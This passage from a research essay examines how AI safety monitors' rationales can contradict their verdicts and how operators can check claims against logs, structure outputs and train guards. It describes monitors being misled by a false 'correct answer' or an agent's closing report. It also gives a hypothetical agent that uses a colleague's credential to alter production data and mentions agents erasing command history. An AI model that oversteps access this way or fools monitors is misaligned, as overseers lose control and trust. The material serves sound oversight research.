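A claim is testable if some record or experiment would come out differently depending on whether it's true.

| Claim in the rationale | Test |
|---|---|
| "The agent deleted the settings file" | Compare the folder before and after |
| "The function fails on an empty list" | Run it on an empty list |
| "The agent sent the customer list outside the company" | Search the mail and network logs |
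| "This breaks rule 4, which bans deletions outside the project folder" | Compare the deleted path with the folder |
| "The agent's intentions look bad" | None |

Some suspicions about intent are based on a testable fact. For example, "The agent tried to hide the change" may mean that the agent erased its command history, which can be checked in a log. If the suspicion isn't based on anything more specific, only a person can judge it.

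*Lean4Agent* (2026), a system for verifying agents' work, divides conditions in a similar way. It checks precisely defined conditions in the proof language Lean and uses ordinary scripts for others, such as whether a web address works. It uses a language model to check conditions defined only in words.

When code can do the checking, it tends to agree with human annotators more often than a language model does. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested both on 120 desktop tasks that agents had attempted. Code that read the application's state agreed with the annotators on 113 tasks, and a language model that read the agent's steps and screenshots agreed on 95. The model missed small errors, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells.

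But the code needed debugging first. In a separate set of 450 simple tasks, the code disagreed with a reference evaluation on 159 and was wrong on 76 of those. Before repairs, it agreed with people on 85% of the comparison tasks, not far above the language model's 79%.

### Running the reviewer's own fix

Jin and Chen built a claim checker for code review, which they call the Fix-guided Verification Filter. Under their full prompt, a model that rejects a program also has to supply a corrected version. The filter runs the original and the correction on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. There are four outcomes:

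| Original | Correction | Likely explanation | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The code needed no correction | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | The correction broke working code | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | The correction repaired a real bug | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests or the correction may be wrong | Try again |

In the last case, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests. It shows the model the failed tests and asks it to judge again, up to twice. If that doesn't settle the verdict, the filter keeps the rejection.

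Averaged over five models, the filter had these effects:

| Task set | Correct code rejected, before | After | Buggy code accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The largest rise in accepted bugs for any model was 2.5 percentage points, or one of the 40 programs in QuixBugs. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted slightly fewer bugs on two of the task sets. The filter can only turn rejections into acceptances, so that improvement probably came from variation between runs.

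These results depend on having good tests. The benchmark's correct programs should pass the benchmark's tests, so running those tests would have cleared most of them without a reviewer. A company with equally thorough tests could do the same. Many of the remaining wrongful rejections may come from GPT-4o's extra tests, which can check for behavior the task didn't require. Weak tests cause wrongful acceptances, because a buggy program that passes them looks correct.

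The filter also runs only when the model rejects a program and offers a correction. It can therefore reduce false alarms, including over-enforcement, but it never checks a program that the model accepted while describing a bug. Most of Gemini's contradictions were of this kind.

### Testing a fault in something the monitor cleared

For under-enforcement, the checker has to start from the alarming claim instead of a correction. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for written bug reports. One AI agent checks the report's facts, a second writes a program that should trigger the bug, and a third reruns that program independently and examines the result.

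The fact-check alone can be enough. One report said that Wasmtime, a program for running code safely, made a call whose behavior the Rust language leaves undefined. The call was there, but the agent compared two versions of Rust's documentation and found that the rule had changed to allow it.

The system reruns the proof independently because models that have to prove a bug sometimes write a program that doesn't work, or invent its output. It produced 37% more valid proofs for real bugs than coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and rejected 9.7 times as many false reports. From more than 2,000 unreliable reports, it found 121 new bugs, 108 of which developers have confirmed.

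Some bugs are hard to trigger, so failing to reproduce one doesn't show that it is imaginary. The checker therefore needs a third result, "unresolved", besides "confirmed" and "refuted". *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) takes this approach, listing what it couldn't verify and keeping its conclusion cautious. It also warns that a language model asked to assess a report may be swayed by the report itself.

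Reading through unproven claims takes a lot of time. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a programme for reporting security flaws that shut down after receiving many fluent AI-generated reports without working proof. Jin and Chen suggest asking the model for proof at the start, in the form of the exact requirement that the code breaks and an input that makes it fail. A monitor could likewise be required to name the rule, the step in the transcript and the file or account involved, because a rationale without these details is hard to check automatically.

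### Can guards point to the evidence?

To test a claim, software first has to find the relevant part of the transcript. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well safety guards do this. The researchers collected 5,000 examples, each containing a prompt, a model's reasoning and its final answer. Three language models labelled each part as safe or unsafe and quoted the text that justified the label. The researchers kept a quotation only if it appeared word for word in the source and came from a model that agreed with the majority label. If no quotation qualified, people did the labelling.

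Only three of the 18 guards' model families explain their labels. The best guard among them, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had F1 scores of 84% to 88% for its labels but only 12% to 15% for its evidence. The evidence score measures shared words:

evidence score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the guard's evidence + words in the reference quotation)

This formula penalises long explanations and paraphrases. A 100-word explanation that included all of a 10-word quotation would score only 18%. The low scores therefore don't show that guards identify the wrong evidence 85% of the time. But there were real failures, such as one example in which the guard Octopus correctly labelled the prompt, reasoning and answer as unsafe, but its explanations didn't identify the passages that made them unsafe.

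Operators can borrow the word-for-word check by requiring the monitor to quote the transcript and running a text search for each quotation. The search will catch invented quotations, but it won't show that a real quotation supports the claim. For example, a monitor might accurately quote a command to delete a database that the agent had only written in a comment and never run.

### What the checker should see

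Telling the checker how the task turned out may help. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested eight monitors on finding errors in solutions to physics questions, with and without giving them the correct final answer. Having the answer raised their balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound solutions they passed, from 63.7% to 79.6%.

The improvement in recall came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where it rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning, recall fell by 8 points. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. So the study shows no sign that the answer helped monitors find hidden errors, but it doesn't establish that the answer made monitors worse at finding them. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 88.8%.

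The researchers then told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was the known correct one. The monitors' flag rate was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the first error exactly when given no answer, but in 98 of those cases it passed the solution when given the false one. Strong monitors were vulnerable too, with Claude Fable 5's flag rate falling from 83% with no answer to 19% with the false one.

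Monitors also raised false alarms when the supposedly correct answer was false and conflicted with a sound solution. Flags rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new ones blamed a specific step in the middle of the reasoning, even though that step was sound.

A checker that reads "all tests pass" at the end of an agent's transcript, or knows that the monitor cleared the case, could be misled in the same way. It's safer to give the checker one claim and the relevant records, without the verdict or the agent's closing report.

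The records should also be the original ones. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026), models judged the same agent runs with and without the details of what the agent did. When several steps were collapsed into one, or work the agent had delegated was hidden, about 31% of previously correct judgments became wrong or gave no usable verdict. Restoring the details recovered 85.5% of the judgments lost across all conditions tested. Some of the lost judgments were abstentions, which are reasonable when evidence is missing, but they still leave the operator without a decision.

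A model can also look up the evidence itself. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to search the web and inspect files, databases and office documents. This raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The gains were smallest on database tasks, at 2 and 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75, slightly below DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools and slightly above GPT-5 mini with tools.

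Code and language models can share the work of checking. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared ways of scoring agents during training and got the best results when code listed the changes to a database and a language model interpreted them. Code alone sometimes marked correct work as failed because of flaws in the test environment.

### From an alarming sentence to a decision

In a hypothetical case, an agent was asked why a test was failing and changed a live database. The monitor cleared it, but wrote: "The agent used a credential nobody gave it and altered production data. The user asked only for a diagnosis."

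The rationale makes three claims, about the credential, the data and the request. The transcript supplies the agent's machine and the time of the session. Software can then query the database's audit log, which records logins and changes and which the agent must not be able to edit:

```sql
SELECT time, account, database, event
FROM audit_log
WHERE machine = 'agent-14'
  AND time BETWEEN '10:00' AND '10:30'
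ORDER BY time;
```

Suppose it returns two entries:

| Time | Account | Database | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | m.ortiz | production | Login |
| 10:19 | m.ortiz | production | Updated 3 rows |

The second entry shows that the agent altered production data. The software looks up the credential's account in the company's access register and finds that it belongs to a colleague and that neither the user nor the agent has permission to use it. The user's only message is "Find out why this test is failing", so the conversation didn't authorise the login or the change. The company's policy bans both, and the pipeline changes the verdict to "flag". Someone can then restore the three rows and replace the password.

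Other results would lead to other decisions:

| What the records show | Decision |
|---|---|
| The agent used its own account to change production data | Ask a person whether the task allowed the change |
| The agent used the colleague's account on a test copy | Flag the login, but not as a change to production |
| No login or change, in a log that covers every database the agent could reach | Keep the verdict "clear" |
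| The log is missing or incomplete | Treat the claim as unresolved and escalate |

Finding no record of the event in the log refutes the claim only if the log would have recorded it. Even then, the agent may have done something else wrong that the rationale didn't mention, so refuting the claim doesn't prove the agent's behavior was harmless, and the case returns to the monitor's original verdict.

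The same method works for over-enforcement. The monitor flagged the agent that deleted a temporary build folder even though, according to its rationale, the agent had removed only build files. If the file log confirms this and the next build recreates the files, the pipeline can release the case.

Checking claims against logs could save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose the example company can use its logs to settle whether the rationale's claim is true in 80% of its 1,983 under-enforcement cases, including 4 of the 5 violations. Suppose also that the claim is true in all 4 violations and in 10% of the harmless cases it checks, where the agent did what the monitor described but had permission. Reviewers would then have 162 confirmed cases to read. At five minutes each, that is 13.5 hours, or about 3.4 hours per violation instead of 33.

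The other 397 cases, which include one violation, would still take 33 hours to review. The automatic check helps only when the rationale makes a specific claim and the company keeps the records needed to test it.

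## Can a monitor be built so that the two agree, and should it be?

An operator can make contradictions rarer by changing the monitor's output format or by training the monitor. Some formats rule out certain contradictions. But fewer contradictions don't necessarily mean better decisions, because a monitor can also give a wrong verdict and a wrong rationale that supports it.

### The order of the fields

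The simplest choice is to put the reasoning before the verdict, so that a problem identified in the reasoning can still change the verdict. The prompt for the guard ConsisGuard uses this order.

This order doesn't guarantee that the reasoning affects the verdict, as the LeanGuard study showed. It also pushes scores towards the extremes, so an operator who needs a finely graded score may have to get it from a separate run without reasoning.

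### Separate fields for facts, rules and severity

A paragraph of prose can hide the step at which a monitor went wrong. Separate fields make each step visible. For the agent that changed a live database, the record might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | Logged in to the production database as m.ortiz and changed 3 rows |
| Rule broken | 6: never use a credential without permission |
| Permission, quoted from the user | None |
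| Severity | 7 |

The permission field helps with the most common kind of miss in auto mode, where the monitor mistook a remark such as "clean up the PR" for permission. If the monitor has to quote the remark, a reviewer can see at once that it doesn't authorise the action. The separate severity field helps with monitors that name a violation and then give it a low score, because the operator can flag every breach of rule 6 regardless of its score.

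It's probably better to ask for all the fields in one call. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues had judges assess five criteria either together or in separate calls. Separate calls lowered the average F1 score by only 0.2 points when the judges gave no rationales, but by 3.0 points when they did, with all twelve judges doing worse. The rationales from separate calls were twice as long, but less of their content was supported by the human annotators' reasons. The comparison with a monitor is imperfect because criteria such as relevance and naturalness are more independent of each other than a fact and the rule it breaks.

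The monitor also has to interpret the rules the same way each time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which introduced a set of consistency tests called SAGE, had judges write a rubric once for each question and use it for every pair of answers. This reduced its two measures of inconsistency by 16.1% and 11.0%. A monitor usually has a written policy, but it might count a staging server as "production" in one transcript and not in another. The operator could settle such questions once and add the answers to the prompt.

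### Fixing the evidence before scoring

A monitor can also choose its evidence to suit a verdict it already favours. The Proof-Before-Preference procedure tries to prevent this by locking the judge's quoted notes before it scores. Tapwal and colleagues tested it by rewriting one of two equivalent summaries in a more confident tone:

| Procedure | Shift towards the confident summary | Explanations that echoed the cue |
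|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 4–11 points | 48–67% |
| Set criteria, no locked evidence | 8–14 points | 50–70% |
| Locked evidence, then scores | 0–2 points | 18–26% |

Criteria alone made the judges easier to sway, so the locked evidence seems to be what helped. Judges with locked evidence also declared 82–94% of comparisons a tie when they saw no labels, which left few verdicts to shift. This could also explain why they were harder to sway, but judges with criteria alone declared ties in 71–84% of comparisons, and their verdicts shifted the most.

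Ties were the right answer here because the summaries had the same content. In a monitor, the same caution could produce more "can't tell" answers and more work for reviewers. The test also used small models and measured whether irrelevant cues changed their verdicts, not whether the verdicts were accurate.

For a monitor, one call could list the relevant steps with quotations, and a second could apply the policy to that list without seeing the rest of the transcript. The second call then couldn't invent evidence to support its verdict, but it also couldn't detect a password theft that the first call had left off the list.

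### Letting code choose the label

The last step is to stop asking the model for a label and calculate it from the fields:

```python
ALWAYS_FLAG = {6}  # rules with no minor breaches

def verdict(findings):
    for f in findings:
        if f.rule is None or f.permission_quote:
            continue
        if f.rule in ALWAYS_FLAG or f.severity >= 5:
            return "flag"
    return "clear"
```

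The function skips findings that break no rule or that the user permitted. It flags the rest if they break rule 6 or have a severity of at least 5. This keeps the label consistent with the fields, but the fields can still contradict each other. For example, the monitor might describe the stolen password under "Fact" and leave "Rule broken" empty. Tapwal and colleagues' procedure came close to this design, but their prompt had the judge add up its own scores.

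Code also makes the label follow the findings when they are wrong. Flagging every case where the monitor describes a violation is the same as trusting the rationale, which in the example company caught only one more violation and nearly tripled the false alarms. The monitor's own verdicts had been filtering out many mistaken or trivial findings, so the code needs explicit exemptions and thresholds to do the same. But the operator can read those rules, test them on old cases and change them without retraining anything.

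### Training a guard to follow its own reasoning

Wang and colleagues trained ConsisGuard so that its rationale would follow from a written safety policy and its decision from the rationale. An AI evaluator rates both links, called policy grounding and decision entailment, from 1 to 10. An outright contradiction gets at most a 3 for entailment. The consistency score is a weighted average:

consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

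To produce training examples, the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 the policy, a text and the correct label, and had it write a rationale. They discarded examples with low consistency scores and trained the guard on the rest.

A second stage of training works on the guard's internal components. The researchers identified the attention heads, which pass information between words, that most affected the rationale, and those that most affected the decision. They summarised each group's average activity as a vector, v_R for the rationale and v_Y for the decision. Highly consistent examples supplied the target vectors, marked with asterisks, and training penalised departures from them:

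penalty = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first two terms keep each vector near its target. The third grows when the two vectors drift from their targets in different ways, which might mean the decision is diverging from the reasoning.

The 7-billion-parameter ConsisGuard had an average F1 of 81.6 on harmful prompts and 81.7 on harmful responses. GuardReasoner, a slightly larger reasoning guard, scored 80.8 and 81.2, while ConsisGuard's starting model scored 69.9 and 68.1. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from the filtered examples, since the internal alignment added only 0.5 points on prompts and 0.9 on responses. Both under-enforcement and over-enforcement became less common.

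The researchers also compared ConsisGuard with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model to prefer the better of two outputs, and with versions that left out one of the two filters. The results on harmful prompts were:

| Version | F1 | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.9 | 8.39 |
| DPO | 80.7 | 9.65 |
| ConsisGuard | 81.6 | 9.36 |
| ConsisGuard without the policy-grounding filter | 79.9 | 9.20 |
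| ConsisGuard without the entailment filter | 80.9 | 9.22 |

The most consistent guard wasn't the most accurate. But the differences are small, and the paper gives the untrained model a consistency score of 8.39 in one comparison and 8.02 in another. The scores may also overstate ConsisGuard's consistency, because its training examples were selected using the same kind of score.

Leaving out the policy-grounding filter reduced F1 by 1.7 points, and leaving out the entailment filter reduced it by 0.7. Checking rationales against the policy therefore seems to have improved accuracy more than checking them against the decision did.

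### Rewarding the right reasons

A rationale can fit both the policy and the verdict but miss the reasons that matter to people. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a score called Rationale Consistency, which compares a judge's reasons with a person's reasons, not with the judge's own verdict as the name might suggest.

The researchers began with comparisons of two AI answers for which human experts had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons. The judge listed its own five main reasons before giving a verdict, and another model matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. Partial matches counted for less than full ones:

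Rationale Consistency = average of (total match score ÷ number of human reasons)

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini gave about equally accurate verdicts, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency score was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user wanted adverts of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, and both models chose the right set. o3 counted the characters and noticed that the other set never named the product, and its reasons matched three of the four that humans gave. o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length, and its reasons matched none of the four.

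A monitor that flags the right transcript because the agent's tone seems odd will probably miss the next violation if the agent sounds normal.

The best of the 19 judge models scored only about 0.4, but a judge can score below 1 even if all its reasons are valid. People may leave out valid reasons, and a judge that can list only five reasons can't match all of a person's seven. Scores were almost identical whether Qwen-Plus or DeepSeek-R1 did the matching.

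The researchers then trained judges with reinforcement learning. One version earned a reward only for correct verdicts. The other earned the product of two rewards, one for the verdict and one for matching the human reasons, with more credit for putting those reasons near the top of the list. Training changed the rationales as follows:

| | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
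|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Consistency | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale Consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the rationales vaguer and more one-sided, even as the judge learned to choose the right answer. Rewarding the rationales as well reversed both changes and improved accuracy. The larger judge's score rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well judges choose between answers.

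When the researchers multiplied the two rewards, 0.9% of the judge's rationales contradicted its verdicts, compared with 16.5% when they added the rewards with a weight of 0.8 on the reasons and 0.2 on the verdict. Yet the judge with more contradictions had a slightly higher average score on the two benchmarks (85.5% against 84.6%), so a low contradiction rate is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy.

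### Should the monitor give a rationale at all?

If a monitor gives only a label, it has no stated reasoning to contradict. The SAGE tests are some evidence against building monitors this way, because most judges became less consistent when they gave verdicts without explanations. The tests measured how often a judge's preference failed to reverse when the two answers swapped places, and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of six answers.

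The effect varied most across judges on the harder comparisons, where the answers came from a single model. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52% there, while stronger judges such as DeepSeek-V3 remained stable.

A stable judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that called every comparison a tie would have perfect scores on both SAGE measures. Across different models, the measures correlate closely with error rates, at almost 0.9, but a change that makes one model more stable won't necessarily make it more accurate.

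PRIMEAPE measured agreement with people instead. Requesting rationales raised the average F1 by 1.4 points when the judges assessed all the criteria in one call and lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each one separately. The 1.4-point gain came from the three judges that most often failed to give a readable verdict. They gained 7.0 points on average, largely because more of their verdicts became readable. The averages imply that the other nine lost about half a point on average, and six of those nine scored lower. Better formatting instructions might have helped the first three as much.

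Yang and colleagues tested monitors of AI agents, which neither of the other two studies did. Asking these monitors for evidence made them miss fewer violations but usually raise more false alarms. An operator therefore has to compare prompts with and without that request on labelled cases of the kind the monitor will see.

A rationale may be worth requesting even if it doesn't improve the verdict, because it gives reviewers a claim to check. The operator can keep a label-only verdict and request the rationale in a separate run, so that asking for reasons can't affect the label. The second run costs more, and a mismatch between the label and the rationale could then come from random variation between runs.

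### The objection to training for agreement

Training can remove a contradiction by correcting the verdict or by changing the rationale to match it. If the verdict is wrong, changing the rationale leaves the mistake in place and removes a warning sign.

In the example company, training could remove all 1,983 under-enforcement cases, 5 of which are real violations, in either of two ways:

| | Before training | Verdicts change | Rationales change |
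|---|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| Violations missed, with a warning in the rationale | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Violations missed, with no warning | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| False alarms | 999 | 2,977 | 999 |

The contradiction rate would be the same in the last two columns, but neither outcome is ideal. The best training would correct the verdict in the 5 violations and the rationale in the 1,978 harmless cases, but that requires knowing which cases are violations.

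ConsisGuard's training may teach the guard to justify whichever answer it picks. DeepSeek-R1 had the correct label when it wrote the example rationales, so its task was to justify a known answer, but the guard has no such label when it reviews new cases. The evaluator's instructions also require the rationale for a "harmless" decision to rule out every possible harm. A guard trained to meet that standard might argue just as thoroughly that a violation it has missed is harmless.

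Training a monitor's reasoning to match its verdict can remove warnings that the verdict is wrong, and how many it removes depends on the monitor. In PRIMEAPE, the rationales for wrong verdicts almost never pointed to the correct one, so training could remove few warnings. Qwen3-32B's reasoning often stayed right when user pressure led the model to a wrong answer, so rewriting that reasoning to match the answer would remove many more.

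One reply is to require the rationale to fit the policy and the facts as well as the verdict. ConsisGuard's policy-grounding score checks for this, and removing that filter hurt accuracy more than removing the entailment filter. But an AI evaluator assigns the score, and if it overlooks the same stolen password as the monitor, it will approve the monitor's reassuring rationale.

Another approach is to reward agreement only when the verdict is correct. With the multiplied reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a wrong verdict gets no reward, however persuasive or accurate its rationale. Training therefore doesn't directly encourage persuasive defences of wrong verdicts, but it also gives the judge no incentive to write an accurate rationale that would reveal the error. The added reward still credits accurate reasons given with a wrong verdict, which may be why Wang and colleagues found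 more contradictions with it. They regard those contradictions as a defect, but an operator who reviews contradictions might find them useful. That depends on how often the rationale was right, and the published comparison gives only the contradiction rates.

The operator can also audit accuracy separately, using human-labelled cases left out of training. The audit should measure missed violations, false alarms and, when the verdict misses a violation, how often the rationale describes it anyway. If the contradiction rate falls but the number of missed violations doesn't, the training has probably only changed the rationales.

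A direct test would be to train two copies of a monitor on the same cases, one for accurate verdicts alone and the other for both accurate verdicts and agreement between reasoning and verdict. Researchers would plant known violations in realistic transcripts, set both monitors to the same false-positive rate, and compare recall. Readers who can't see the verdicts would then check whether each monitor's rationales for the violations it missed contain a warning. Reliably detecting a fall from 25% to 15% in the share of misses with a warning would take about 250 misses from each monitor, or about 1,250 planted violations at 80% recall.

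The comparison should also count the violations that people could find by reviewing contradictions. In the example, reviewers who check every flag and every under-enforcement case would open 3,062 transcripts and find 85 violations, if they make no mistakes. A retrained monitor that never contradicts itself would be an improvement only if it caught more than 85 violations with the same number of flags.
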